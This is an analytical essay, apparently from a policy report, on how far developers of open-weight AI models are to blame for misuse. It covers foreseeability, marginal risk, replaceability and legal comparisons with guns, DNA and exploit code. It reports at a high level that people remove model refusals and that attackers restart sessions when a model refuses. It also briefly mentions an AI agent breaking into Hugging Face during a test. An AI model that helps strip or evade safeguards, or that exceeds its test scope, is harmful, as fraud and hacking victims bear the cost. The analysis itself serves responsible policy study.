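*On the modification and revocation of open source licences* (2024) points out that even developers who test their models carefully will not anticipate every misuse, because tests cover only a narrow range of uses. But a developer can be responsible without having predicted the exact event. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) explains that the test in negligence law is whether someone could foresee the type of risk. It alludes to a well-known American case in which a worker was cleaning a machine with petrol in a room with an open flame when a rat caught fire and ignited the fumes. Anybody could have foreseen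 a fire in those conditions, even though nobody could have predicted that a rat would start it.

Whether a developer can foresee a type of harm depends on how broadly the type is described. Almost any developer can foresee harm in general, but none can foresee a particular scam against a particular pensioner. A sensible description is just specific enough for the developer to have known which precaution to take. Help with making a pathogen and help with writing phishing emails call for different precautions, so a developer should consider them separately. Phishing emails in French and German call for the same precautions, so they can be considered together.

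### Does foreseeing misuse prove too much?

A hammer manufacturer can foresee that some customer will hit somebody with a hammer, yet hardly anyone blames the manufacturer. Trusilo and Danks raise this comparison and answer that AI differs from earlier technologies because it can improve so many others at once. Aircraft technology can make a missile fly, for example, but cannot also help design the missile and select its target. This difference affects how much harm AI could do, but it does not make the harm more foreseeable, since the hammer manufacturer can also predict misuse.

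A hammer's manufacturer is excused when someone uses it as a weapon because a hammer can do only limited damage, and because any change that made it useless as a weapon would also make it useless for driving nails. The developer of a small model that writes stories can offer similar excuses. These excuses would not help the developer of a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen, if leaving some specialist material out of the training data would have kept the model from gaining that ability.

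Developers may be able to limit the harm from removed safeguards by filtering harmful material out of the training data. The UK AI Security Institute and its partners found that this could be over ten times more effective against malicious fine-tuning than defences added afterwards, without a significant loss of performance. Filtering on this scale is difficult and error-prone. It is also much less useful against fraud, because writing a persuasive email requires no specialist knowledge that a developer could leave out. Developers may therefore be least able to prevent the harms that are easiest to foresee, so it would be a mistake to assign blame by foreseeability alone.

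Another objection is that predicting that some users will do wrong is different from knowing a particular wrongdoer. The neighbour who lent her rifle to a killer could have refused only him, but a developer that publishes weights can refuse fraudsters only by refusing everyone, including hospitals and universities. This difference affects what the developer has to do more than whether it has to do anything. An engineer who stops disinfecting a town's water to save money is not excused by being unable to name the people who will fall ill. The same is true when the harm depends on another person's choice, as with the worker who left the keys in the bulldozer. However, someone who foresees harm only statistically usually shows less disregard for the victim than someone who helps a known killer, and so deserves less blame.

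The broadest objection is that this standard would condemn all general-purpose technology. Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) compares open weights to open-source software, which supports most of the internet. Criminals use that software too, as its programmers could have predicted, but it would be absurd to treat all those programmers as wrongdoers.

The argument does not require this, because a programmer who is responsible under its third step can answer by pointing to large benefits, a small additional danger and the lack of any precaution that would have helped. A person can consistently foresee a risk and still think it worth taking. The letter's signatories take a similar position on AI. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, more than 70 companies, including Google and Microsoft,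 accept that open-weight models carry "real and distinct risks" but oppose a ban.

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed a rule that gives a rough way to judge whether a developer should take a precaution. Under the rule, a person should take a precaution if it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. Suppose a release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing £500 million of damage, and a precaution would halve that chance. The expected saving is £250,000, so the developer should take the precaution if it costs £100,000, but perhaps not if it costs £1 million. The rule is hard to apply because nobody knows the real probabilities, and it treats deaths as sums of money. But because it considers severity as well as probability, it shows why a developer may have to guard against an unlikely catastrophe while accepting some very likely minor misuse.

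Developers who publish weights should be held to an even higher standard of foresight because they cannot reverse the release. A company that runs a closed model can partly make up for poor foresight by monitoring how people use it and correcting mistakes. A developer that publishes weights has to consider everything people may do with them for years, including with removal tools and add-on software that do not exist yet. The UK AI Security Institute notes that stopping downloads can still slow the spread and that a safer replacement can make the old model obsolete sooner. These measures can reduce the harm from a bad prediction but cannot eliminate it.

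*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), which discusses AI agents and criminal law, warns against assuming that developers can forecast AI's benefits accurately but can't forecast its harms at all. A developer that justifies a release by what thousands of strangers will build with it is relying on statistical foresight, so it can't consistently reject the same kind of foresight about strangers who will use the release for crime.

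Some people argue that there is no point in requiring safeguards that anyone can remove. Tech Policy Press reports this as a common argument against including open models in government safety reviews. It is a fair criticism of relying on refusals, but a developer that knows its model's refusals will be removed has more reason to find out what the model can do without them, and to decide on that basis whether to publish it. Hadley is not aware of any major open-weight release whose developer has published a test of how well its safeguards resist removal. OpenAI's tests of modified copies of gpt-oss come close, although they mainly measured what a tampered model could do.

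### Hobbyists and small laboratories

How much a careful person could have foreseen depends on their expertise and resources. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* suggests that developers, as experts, probably owe a higher standard of care than everyday users. A hobbyist who trains a small model at home falls somewhere between the two.

Developers can easily find out that people remove safeguards, since the findings are public and a few minutes on Hugging Face will turn up thousands of examples. It is harder to find out whether a modified model could help someone make a weapon, because testing this takes specialists. A hobbyist can't reasonably do such testing but seldom needs to, since a small home-made model is unlikely to be capable of it and may never attract anyone who wants to modify it.

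Some precautions take almost no effort. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a checklist on which developers can state that fine-tuning can bypass a model's safeguards and that derivatives may not keep its safety properties. Even a hobbyist could fill in that part. It would warn a company building a product on the model, but it would not stop a fraudster.

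*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, proposes making the conditions for release stricter as the risk rises. This could spare hobbyists without exempting every small organization. The danger should count for more than the size of the developer. A laboratory with ten employees may be able to produce a very capable model, particularly by training an existing one further, and its small budget would not make the harm to victims any less serious. If it cannot afford to investigate a serious risk, it can ask a better-equipped organization to test the model, or keep the weights private until someone has tested it. Similarly, a small drug company that cannot afford a safety trial is expected not to sell the drug.

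## Whether a release makes a difference if other models exist

A developer can accept that people will misuse its model and still deny that publishing it made anything worse. It may argue that criminals already had similar models and would have used one of those instead. This replaceability defence is a version of the old excuse "if I don't, someone else will", and fine-tuners, repackagers and model hubs can use it too.

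### Measuring the difference

The defence is a claim about marginal risk, which is the probability of harm with the release minus the probability without it. If the chance of a serious attack next year is 5% with the model and 4% without it, the marginal risk is one percentage point, however many attackers use the model.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, propose six steps for assessing marginal risk:

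1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model and what resources they have.
2. Establish how much of this harm people could already do without open models.
3. Establish which defences already exist, such as spam filters and criminal laws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm despite those defences.
5. Ask how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

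"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" assesses the marginal risk of open models, meaning the risk they add to what existing technology already allows, and reaches different results for two threats. It rates the marginal risk as low for software that finds security weaknesses automatically. Attackers had used such tools for years, defenders could use them too, and the researchers knew of no case in which a criminal had succeeded with an open model. It rates the marginal risk as considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but open models made them much easier for non-experts to produce, and there were already real victims. A developer therefore needs to consider separately for each harm whether a release makes a difference.

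The result also depends on what "without the release" means. A developer could keep its model off the market, or sell access through a service it monitors. Kapoor and colleagues allow either comparison, but warn against assuming that a closed service is safe, since its safeguards can fail too.

Suppose 100 people want to break into companies' computers, and all use a newly released model that someone has modified to remove its refusals. Without the release, 90 would have used another modified model and 10 would have given up. If each attacker has a 10% chance of success, the release raises the expected number of successful attacks from nine to ten, so its marginal effect is one attack, even though the new model is used in all ten.

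With that one extra victim, the chance that at least one attack succeeds rises only from 99.992% to 99.997%. It therefore makes more sense to compare the expected number of victims for common crimes, and the probability is more useful for a rare catastrophe.

The example also assumes that the other model is just as good. If it had given each of the 90 attackers only a 6% chance of success, they would have succeeded 5.4 times on average, and the release would add 4.6 successful attacks instead of one. A developer who argues that the attackers would have used something else therefore has to show that they would have done about as much harm with it.

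For the same reason, the developer should compare a modified copy of its own model with the best modified copies already available. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends judging a model by what a well-resourced person could get out of it through fine-tuning.

### Ten developers with the same excuse

Suppose ten developers publish equally capable models in the same month, and 100 attackers use them. If any one developer had held back, the attackers using its model would have switched to one of the other nine, and there would still have been 100 attackers. If all ten had held back, only 20 of them would have attacked, using older tools. Each developer can truthfully say that its own release added no attackers, even though the ten releases together added 80.

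Models usually come out one after another, each a little better than the last. Each developer can then excuse its release by calling the increase in attacks small, because it measures from a level that earlier releases have already raised. Suppose there are 100 successful attacks a year and each of ten releases increases the number by 10%. There are 110 after the first release and about 259 after the tenth.

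Tse and colleagues accept that a model adds minimal risk if it merely replicates abilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere. But they warn that small increases in risk can compound over successive releases, even when each release looks acceptable on its own, and they advise developers to review the cumulative trend periodically. The warning is somewhat more credible because Z.ai helped write the framework, and Z.ai publishes open-weight models and could itself point to other available models to justify a release.

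A release can also help to create its own substitutes. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre judged in an assessment of AI threats up to 2027 that publishing capable open models probably makes it easier to build similar ones. If so, the later models like its own that a developer cites in its defence are partly a result of its release.

### What philosophers say about the excuse

In 1975 the philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the claim that "it makes no difference whether or not I do it". Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013) retells his best-known example, in which 100 bandits raid a village where 100 people are eating lunch. In the first week, each bandit eats one villager's meal. The next week they feel guilty, but notice that every lunch consists of 100 beans and that nobody can taste the difference one bean makes. So each bandit takes one bean from every plate. The villagers lose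 their whole lunch again, although no bandit has made a noticeable difference to anyone.

Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a fraction of the total harm, a view that Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) explains as his Principle of Divisibility. The bandits steal 10,000 beans between them, so each one's share is 100 beans, or one lunch. The principle is a good answer to the developers whose successive releases each increased attacks by 10%, because their contributions were small but real and added up.

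The argument is less convincing when somebody else would have taken the beans. If a 101st bandit is waiting outside the village to replace anyone who drops out, a bandit who stays at home saves no beans. Each of the ten developers who published in the same month is in this position, because every attacker could have used one of the other nine models instead.

Philosophers call such a harm overdetermined, meaning that more than enough people acted to bring it about. Suppose two people independently put a lethal dose of poison into the same glass. Neither changes whether the victim dies, but it would be absurd to say that neither did wrong. Parfit (1984), in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, rejected assigning each person a share of the total. He argued instead that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together cause harm, even if the harm would have happened without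 that act. On this view, each of the ten releases could be wrong because together they added 80 attackers.

It is hard to say who belongs to the set. An eleventh developer, for example, might have published a similar model that nobody downloaded. Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, considers two main possibilities. An act might belong because of how it relates to the other acts, or because it has some causal connection to the harm other than making a difference to it. The causal test suits models better, because it includes developers whose models attackers used and excludes the eleventh.

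Parfit later changed his mind, writing in a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), that "the mistake was mine" and that we never need to appeal to the effects of what people do together. But even if only the effects of each developer's own act matter, the ten developers do not escape responsibility, because none of them knows what the others will do. If a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that the other nine will all hold back, its release adds 4 attackers on average (5% of 80). The expected difference is zero only if someone else is certain to publish.

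*Overdetermination and Obligation* rejects Parfit's original view for another reason. It argues that when a person's act makes no difference, his intentions determine whether the act is wrong, and that they also affect whether he is liable to pay compensation. This would favour most developers, who publish models for ordinary users and do not want anyone to commit fraud. But intentions can't be all that matters for blame. If two workers each left the keys in a bulldozer and a vandal took one, neither would be excused by having meant no harm.

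Theories of complicity partly accept the excuse that other models exist. On Lepora and Goodin's checklist, a contribution that others would have supplied is not essential, so it counts for less, but it is still a contribution. The excuse does not reduce the blame of someone who shares the criminal's purpose. If the neighbour who lent her rifle to a killer had known that the man next door would have lent him another, hardly anyone would think much better of her, because she knowingly helped with a particular murder.

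A developer that publishes a general-purpose model knows of no such plan, so its blame depends on whether the benefits justified the additional risk. The availability of other models affects how much risk the release adds, so it matters much more to the developer's blame than to the neighbour's.

### A trial with novices in a biology laboratory

The arguments so far have used invented numbers, and real ones are scarce. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment on whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work that could be misused. In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks modelled on the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models as well as the internet,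 and 76 to use the internet without AI.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group, a difference far too small to be meaningful. The AI group did better on some narrower measures. In that group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining the results of all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

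So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the researchers would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

The trial is relevant to the replaceability defence because it measured the effect of having AI at all. If the leading models together gave novices only modest help, one more model of similar ability could hardly have added much. This is reasonable evidence that open models published by mid-2025 added little to what a beginner could do in a laboratory.

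The trial is much weaker evidence about modified open models today. Participants used closed models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The companies' safety classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests, were switched off, which is not the same as removing a model's own refusals. Participants also had a fully equipped laboratory, which a terrorist would have to find or build, and the trial did not test what a trained biologist could achieve. Models have also improved since then. Many participants got stuck because the AI gave them incorrect genetic sequences, and Hong and colleagues note that newer specialist models make far fewer such errors. They warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

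### Faster and cheaper cyberattacks

The evidence on hacking is more recent and suggests the opposite. On 24 November 2026, three NCSC officials reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combine software designed for testing an organization's defences with either cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed models. The officials said that neither the attacks nor the weaknesses they exploit are new, and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything the agency had seen. However, attackers can now work faster, more cheaply and more persistently.

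Open models can increase harm without creating a new kind of harm, so a lack of novelty does not prove that they add nothing. If a burglar could suddenly try every door in a city, more people would lose their belongings, even though the way of breaking in was not new. By this standard, the finding is evidence of a real marginal effect from AI. It also makes part of Kapoor and colleagues' 2024 conclusion out of date, because they knew of no successful attacks of this kind at the time and assumed that defenders would keep their advantage in tools.

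It is harder to say how much of the effect comes from open models. The officials mention open models and illegal resellers together, so at least some attackers have another source. If every open model vanished, some attackers would presumably buy resold access instead. Resold access would be an imperfect substitute, because the companies running the closed models could find and close the accounts.

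The finding is even weaker evidence about the effect of removing refusals. Eric Loui, an analyst at the security firm CrowdStrike, told a conference that hackers easily overcome the safeguards of older open models such as DeepSeek, and that if a model refuses, they can start a new session and try again. In an attack on a healthcare organization in Argentina, the hacker gave only rudimentary instructions, and the AI found and exploited a weakness within 90 minutes. If ordinary models are this compliant, a modified copy may save an attacker some time without making any new attack possible. This is a better defense for the people who remove refusals than for the original developers, who published the abilities that the attackers use.

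The effect probably also depends on the attacker. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* describes Russian hackers who adapt and retrain open models instead of developing their own. A government could probably manage without open models, at greater expense. An amateur with no money might have no alternative, and in that case would be one of the ten in the earlier example who would have given up.

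### How much the defence excuses

The defence reduces blame only if the developer had good reason before the release to think that criminals could already get an equally useful model. Each of the two poisoners can point out afterwards that the victim would have died anyway, but neither knew that when he poured the poison. Similarly, a developer that publishes a dangerous model without checking what else is available is no less to blame if it later learns that a rival had already published a similar one. OpenAI did check, by comparing modified copies of gpt-oss with existing open models.

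Good evidence that comparable or better models were already available can greatly reduce a developer's responsibility. Releasing a small model that is clearly weaker than those people have been downloading for a year adds little danger. The developer of the most capable open model in the world can hardly use this defence, at least on the day of release.

Developers seldom mention that this defence also weakens the case for the release's benefits. If criminals could easily have used another model, hospitals and universities probably could have too, so the release brings little benefit to set against even a small risk. A developer can sometimes show that its model is hard to replace only for legitimate users, for example because it works well in a language that other models handle badly. Without such a reason, it can't claim that the model's benefits are indispensable while arguing that criminals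 could easily have used another one. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework offers no way to weigh the marginal benefits of a release against its marginal risk.

The existence of other models has less effect on a developer's obligations. The developer still has to find out what its model adds to those already available, because it can't otherwise support the claim that its release made no difference. If attackers use its model, the developer should still warn others and help investigators, even if the attackers could have used a different one.

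A developer has a weaker duty to take expensive precautions alone if attackers could use other models instead. In the example of Learned Hand's rule, a £100,000 precaution was worth taking because it prevented £250,000 of expected damage. If 90% of that damage would happen through other models anyway, the precaution prevents only £25,000 and no longer seems worthwhile. But if ten developers in the same position all adopt it, the attackers have no unprotected model to switch to. Together, the ten spend £1 million and prevent £2.5 million of damage.

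The availability of other models weakens each developer's duty to act alone, but it gives all of them a reason to act together, for example by agreeing on common tests and limits for release. Such an agreement is hard to reach. *Beyond the Binary* points out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. A developer whose rivals refuse to cooperate may not have to make a large sacrifice for almost no result, but it should still be willing to cooperate and should take precautions that are easy enough to be worthwhile on their own.

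## Comparisons with guns, chemicals and hacking tools

Supporters of releasing an open model often compare its developer to a toolmaker, while critics compare it to an arms dealer. Whether the same judgement about blame should apply depends on how closely the model resembles a tool or a weapon. Five features matter most: how much of the product's use is harmful, how severe the harm can be, how easily people can copy it, whether anyone can screen buyers, and whether the maker can recall it.

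### Ordinary tools

One defence of the original developer compares it to a hammer manufacturer, which couldn't make a hammer useless as a weapon without also making it useless for carpentry. AI developers often have more choice. Trusilo and Danks note that adapting an AI system to a new purpose can take very little effort or a great deal, and suggest that developers may have a duty to make dangerous adaptations harder, even if they can't make them impossible.

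A shopkeeper who sells a kitchen knife to a man shouting threats against his wife cannot claim ignorance of the danger. A developer that publishes a model's weights gets no such warning, because it never meets the people who download them. Someone with one copy of a model can also harm far more people than someone with a hammer, for instance by using it to write thousands of fraudulent emails.

### Firearms and known wrongdoers

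Guns are a harsher comparison because their basic function is to injure or kill. Their supply chain also looks more like an open model's, since the large American manufacturers sell to distributors, who sell to dealers, who sell to customers.

In 2021 Mexico sued seven of these manufacturers over guns that dealers had sold illegally to traffickers supplying drug cartels. It alleged that the manufacturers knew which dealers were breaking the law and kept supplying them for profit. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (Kagan, 2025). The Court had little doubt that illegal sales took place and that the manufacturers knew about them. But under federal law, a person aids a crime only if he takes part in it and wants it to succeed, and Mexico had plausibly alleged only that the manufacturers were indifferent.

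Kagan contrasts the manufacturers with a mail-order pharmacy whose conviction the Court upheld in 1943. The pharmacy sold one small-town doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain morphine tablets a month, when an average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. That is at least 300 times as much morphine. It also gave him discounts on his largest orders, used high-pressure sales methods, and carried on after officials warned that lawbreaking doctors were buying from it. The gun manufacturers had treated rogue dealers the same as other dealers.

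A developer that publishes weights for everyone on the same terms is similar to the gun manufacturers. A hosting provider that gave a volume discount to a customer it knew was running scams would be much more like the pharmacy.

However, the ruling is a poor guide to blame in general. A 2005 law protects American gun companies from most lawsuits over criminal misuse, and Mexico tried to get round it by alleging that the manufacturers had aided a crime. Carelessness was not enough to support that allegation, but it can be enough for moral blame. Kagan calls the manufacturers' alleged indifference "a lesser wrong" and accepts that responsible manufacturers might well impose controls on their distribution chains.

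The Court also relied on the manufacturers' distance from the dealers and on the lack of evidence that the manufacturers knew which dealers were breaking the law. A model developer may know more than a gun manufacturer but have less control. It can look up uncensored versions of its model on Hugging Face and see which accounts published them, but it can't cut off those accounts' supply, because they already have the weights. A fine-tuner can supply a million people from one download, whereas a gun dealer needs another gun for every sale.

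### Chemicals and DNA

Sellers of some dangerous goods have to consider who is buying. Farmers use ammonium nitrate as a fertilizer, and terrorists have used it in bombs. European Union rules require businesses to report suspicious purchases of explosives precursors, which are chemicals that can be used to make bombs. The rules also restrict sales of some precursors to the public. Companies that make DNA to order have a similar problem, because a customer could ask for part of a dangerous virus. Many compare each order with the genetic sequences of known pathogens and check that the customer has a legitimate use for it.

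These practices support duties for hubs and hosting providers, since they deal with the people who obtain or use a model. Sellers have a duty to check even when a product has many legitimate uses. Nearly everyone who buys fertilizer uses it to grow plants, but a seller should still ask questions when someone with no land orders two tonnes.

Screening works less well for model downloads than for fertilizer sales. A dishonest fertilizer customer can pass on only what he bought, but one person who republishes a model makes it available to anyone. If a hub approves 500 people to download a dangerous model, and each has a 1% chance of republishing it, the chance that at least one does so is about 99%. A hosting provider is more like a DNA synthesis company, because it can refuse one request without refusing the rest.

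Happe and colleagues point out that setting up a biological laboratory is expensive, which limits abuse, whereas using an existing language model costs very little. Someone who wants an uncensored model for phishing emails can start the same day, while someone who gets past a DNA company's checks still has most of the work to do. Those checks remain useful against biological weapons even if a model gives good instructions, because the user may still have to order the DNA.

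### Copying technology

In copyright law, the US Supreme Court has distinguished between selling a product that people can misuse and promoting the misuse. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), film studios argued that Sony was responsible when customers used its video recorders to infringe copyright. The Court disagreed by five votes to four, because the machines had substantial lawful uses, such as recording a programme to watch later.

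*MGM v. Grokster* (2005) concerned two companies whose file-sharing software people used mostly to swap copyrighted music and films. The software also had lawful uses, but the Court unanimously ruled against the companies because of evidence that they had promoted it for infringement. They had tried to attract former users of Napster, a service that had closed after a similar lawsuit. They had also not tried to filter out copyrighted files, and their advertising income grew as people used the software more. The Court noted that the failure to filter would not have made the companies liable without other evidence of intent.

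This distinction helps us judge fine-tuners and application builders, who choose how to describe what they publish. Suppose two people publish identical uncensored models. One recommends hers for fiction and security testing, and the other advertises his to people who want to write phishing emails. He is more to blame for any resulting fraud. The word "uncensored" doesn't prove bad intent, because novelists and security testers look for it too.

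Whether a seller encouraged misuse is a less helpful test when the harm is severe. Copyright owners mainly lose money, which a court can order someone to repay, so it may be reasonable to hold a seller responsible only for encouraging infringement. That would be too lenient for a model that could help someone kill thousands of people. Its publisher should have to consider the danger even if the model's description doesn't encourage misuse.

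American copyright law also has a rule against offering tools that break digital locks on copyrighted works. This rule is a closer comparison to refusal removal because it concerns the lock itself as well as what people do after opening it. Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, describe how GitHub removed youtube-dl, a program for downloading videos, in October 2020 at the request of the American recording industry's trade association. GitHub restored the program after a public outcry, apparently on legal advice that it used ordinary web technology and did not break a lock. GitHub also set up a $1 million fund to help developers fight similar requests.

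A digital lock mainly protects the copyright owner, who can give someone permission to open it, whereas a model's refusals mainly protect people other than the developer. The developer's licence may allow fine-tuners to modify the model, but the developer can't consent on behalf of the people a modified copy might harm.

### Security software and GitHub's exploit policy

Hacking tools are the most favourable comparison for people who remove refusals from models, because defenders need the tools too. Penetration testers break into a client's computers, with permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. Many use Metasploit, a free toolkit on GitHub. As Gorwa and Veale explain, it includes the EternalBlue attacks on Windows, which criminals used in the worldwide WannaCry ransomware outbreak. Testers use the same code to check whether a system is still vulnerable.

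In March 2021, GitHub had to decide how far this justification extended. Its owner, Microsoft, had just issued patches for four weaknesses in its email server software, Exchange, and announced that Chinese hackers were exploiting them. On 10 March, a researcher named Nguyen Jang published attack code on GitHub that combined two of the weaknesses. GitHub removed it within hours. According to VICE's *Researcher Publishes Code to Exploit Microsoft Exchange Vulnerabilities on Github*, the company accepted that such code had educational value but said it removed this code because hackers were actively exploiting the recent weakness.

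Jang told VICE that the removal was acceptable. He said the code needed some adjustment to work and that he had published it to warn people to patch their servers. Some other researchers were angrier. Packet Storm's *Critics Fume After Github Removes Exploit Code For Exchange Vulnerabilities* (2021) quotes Dave Kennedy, founder of the security firm TrustedSec, who objected that Microsoft had removed research on its own product after issuing a patch. Tavis Ormandy, a researcher at Google, regretted that nobody could share such tools with professionals without also sharing them with attackers, but thought the benefits outweighed the risks. Marcus Hutchins, of the security firm Kryptos Logic, however, called publication reckless because more than 50,000 servers were still unpatched.

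Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, argued in CyberScoop's *GitHub removes researcher’s Exchange Server exploit, sparking industry debate* that published attack code can give organizations the incentive they need to patch their systems. Other analysts replied that some small organizations lack the resources to patch quickly. Matt Graeber, of the security firm Red Canary, suggested that researchers use what they learn from an attack to recommend defences, without publishing the code.

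Who was right depends partly on how much publishing the code raised the risk to unpatched servers and how many owners it led to patch, and nobody had those numbers. Suppose 1,000 servers are vulnerable and each has a 10% chance of being attacked, for an average of 100 attacks. Publishing the code doubles the chance to 20% for every server that remains unpatched. If publication also leads 300 owners to patch their servers, the average rises to 140 attacks. If 600 owners patch, it falls to 80.

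After the dispute, GitHub rewrote its rules. *A call for feedback on our policies around exploits and malware* (Hanley, 2021) proposed that GitHub ban "actively harmful content" but welcome "at-rest code" that supports security research. SecurityWeek reported that the security community was unhappy with this draft too. According to Gorwa and Veale, the draft provided for removing malware tools that supported ongoing attacks, which might have included Jang's code.

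GitHub's *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021) announced the final version of the policy, which explicitly permits dual-use security research and assumes that people publish it with good intentions. The Hacker News (2021) attributes the revision directly to criticism over the Exchange code.

GitHub's policy still takes this approach. Users may not use the site to directly support unlawful attacks that cause technical harm, for example by delivering malicious programs from it. In rare cases of very widespread abuse, GitHub may restrict dual-use code if attackers are using the site to distribute it during an attack. It usually requires people to log in to see the code, and removes the code only as a last resort. Restrictions are temporary where possible, and the code's owner can appeal. Under these rules, Jang's code would probably have stayed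 online unless attackers were fetching it directly from GitHub.

The episode is a useful precedent for people who publish ways to remove refusals, because GitHub consulted security professionals and eventually allowed publication even though attackers could benefit. But exploit code becomes less dangerous as people install the patch, and Jang's code would be useless to criminals if every Exchange server had it. An uncensored model may be just as useful to a fraudster next year, because no software patch can protect a pensioner from a persuasive email. GitHub's rule also concerns technical harms, such as downtime and lost data, so it is a poor guide to fraud or weapons.

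### Hacking agents and the needs of defenders

Happe and colleagues argue that the comparison with older hacking tools fails for AI agents that plan and carry out attacks themselves. Metasploit made attacks available to more people, but it contained a fixed set of them, and its user chose the target. An agent's maker can't list in advance everything it will do or what it might damage, and people with little training can use it. Older tools had some of these properties, but other limits offset the risk. For example, a network scanner could cause a disaster in a power plant, but few people could get close enough to use one there.

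Researchers who build an agent that could attack almost anything also can't follow their usual rules for disclosing weaknesses. Someone who finds a flaw in Microsoft Exchange can tell Microsoft and wait for a patch before publishing, but these researchers have nobody in particular to warn.

Defenders still have a strong case for access to capable models. After an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face during a test of hacking abilities, Hugging Face wanted to investigate with Anthropic's Opus. Opus's cybersecurity safeguards blocked the work, so Hugging Face used an open-weight model instead. This is good evidence that refusals can obstruct legitimate defence and that open weights can help. But it is weaker evidence that defenders need uncensored models, because the account does not suggest that anyone had removed the open model's refusals.

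Some defenders can manage with closed models. In April 2026, Mozilla identified 423 security fixes for its Firefox browser using Claude Mythos Preview, a model to which Anthropic limited access. The monthly average in 2025 was 21.5. A well-known software organization is a good candidate for such access, but a school or small charity may not be. Open models are most valuable to defenders who cannot get approval or cannot afford an expensive service.

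Happe and colleagues favour open-weight models for defence, but recommend that developers keep models with offensive hacking abilities closed and verify their customers' identities. Both pieces of advice are hard to follow together, because general improvements in AI can also make models better at hacking. Mythos Preview, for example, had advanced hacking abilities although Anthropic had not trained it specifically for cybersecurity. If developers keep models that can hack closed, this could eventually include most of the models that defenders want.

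Export controls on hacking software had a similar problem. In 2013 the countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on exports of arms and dual-use goods, added intrusion software to their list of controlled items. Critics objected that this hindered researchers who shared information across borders about security weaknesses. The United States declined to implement the rule as written, and the countries later narrowed it.

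### The five features compared

The entries in this table are rough judgements, since reliable figures for harmful use seldom exist.

| Item | Share of harmful use | Severity | Ease of copying | Ability to screen buyers | Can the maker recall it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer | Tiny | Usually one victim at a time | Hard | Possible, seldom useful | Partly |
| Gun | Small overall, higher among rogue dealers' customers | Death | Hard | Good, if dealers check | Partly, but criminals can ignore a recall |
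| Explosives precursor | Tiny | Many deaths | Hard | Good | Only before use |
| Synthetic DNA | Tiny | Possibly catastrophic | Possible with laboratory skills | Good, order by order | Hardly |
| Copying technology | Varies widely | Mostly financial | Easy for software | Poor | No, for downloaded software |
| Exploit code | Unknown | High until people install the patch | Very easy | Poor once public | No, but a patch can make it useless |
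| Open-weight model with safeguards | Probably small | Depends on its abilities | Very easy | Possible at first, then poor | No |
| Uncensored model | Unknown, probably higher | Depends on its abilities | Very easy | Good only on a hosted service | No |

Most of the lenient judgements concern goods whose danger is limited in some way. A hammer can do little damage, a gun dealer can check customers, and a patch can stop exploit code from working. A capable open-weight model may have no comparable limit, so its developer can't rely on the lenient judgements of Sony and the hammer manufacturer.

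A small share of harmful use is also a weaker defence for models than for physical goods, because models are easy to copy and can reach millions of users, so even a small share can be many people.

### When someone removes the safeguard

In most of these comparisons, the wrongdoer gets the item as its maker sold it, whereas an uncensored model has been altered since its developer released it. Suppose a manufacturer sells guns with safety catches, and a workshop removes the catches and resells the guns. If one goes off in its owner's pocket and wounds a bystander, most people would blame the workshop first, because it knew what it had removed and chose to sell the gun anyway.

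A gun's safety catch prevents accidents but doesn't stop a murderer, who can release it. A model's refusals are meant to prevent deliberate misuse as well, so a closer comparison is a gun with an electronic lock that lets it fire only at a shooting range, but that anyone can remove with a screwdriver. The lock may still stop some impulsive people, but a manufacturer that knows how easily the lock comes off can't treat it as a sufficient reason to sell the gun to everyone.

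Mexico also complained that the manufacturers had not made serial numbers, which help the police trace guns, harder for criminals to file off. The Supreme Court held that this failure did not show that the manufacturers had joined in the crimes. That is a reasonable conclusion about intent, but it does not settle whether a manufacturer that could easily have made a better safeguard was careless.

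The original seller can also share responsibility for what someone does with an altered product. *Amicus Brief of Dean Erwin Chemerinsky and Professor Christopher Kutz* (2025), which supported Mexico's side, cites a 1959 New York case in which a company sold a photographic negative in the ordinary course of business, knowing that the buyer would alter the picture and use it to wrong somebody. The sale counted as substantial assistance. But that company, like the neighbour who lent her rifle, knew what a particular person would do, whereas a developer usually knows only that some users are likely to misuse its model.

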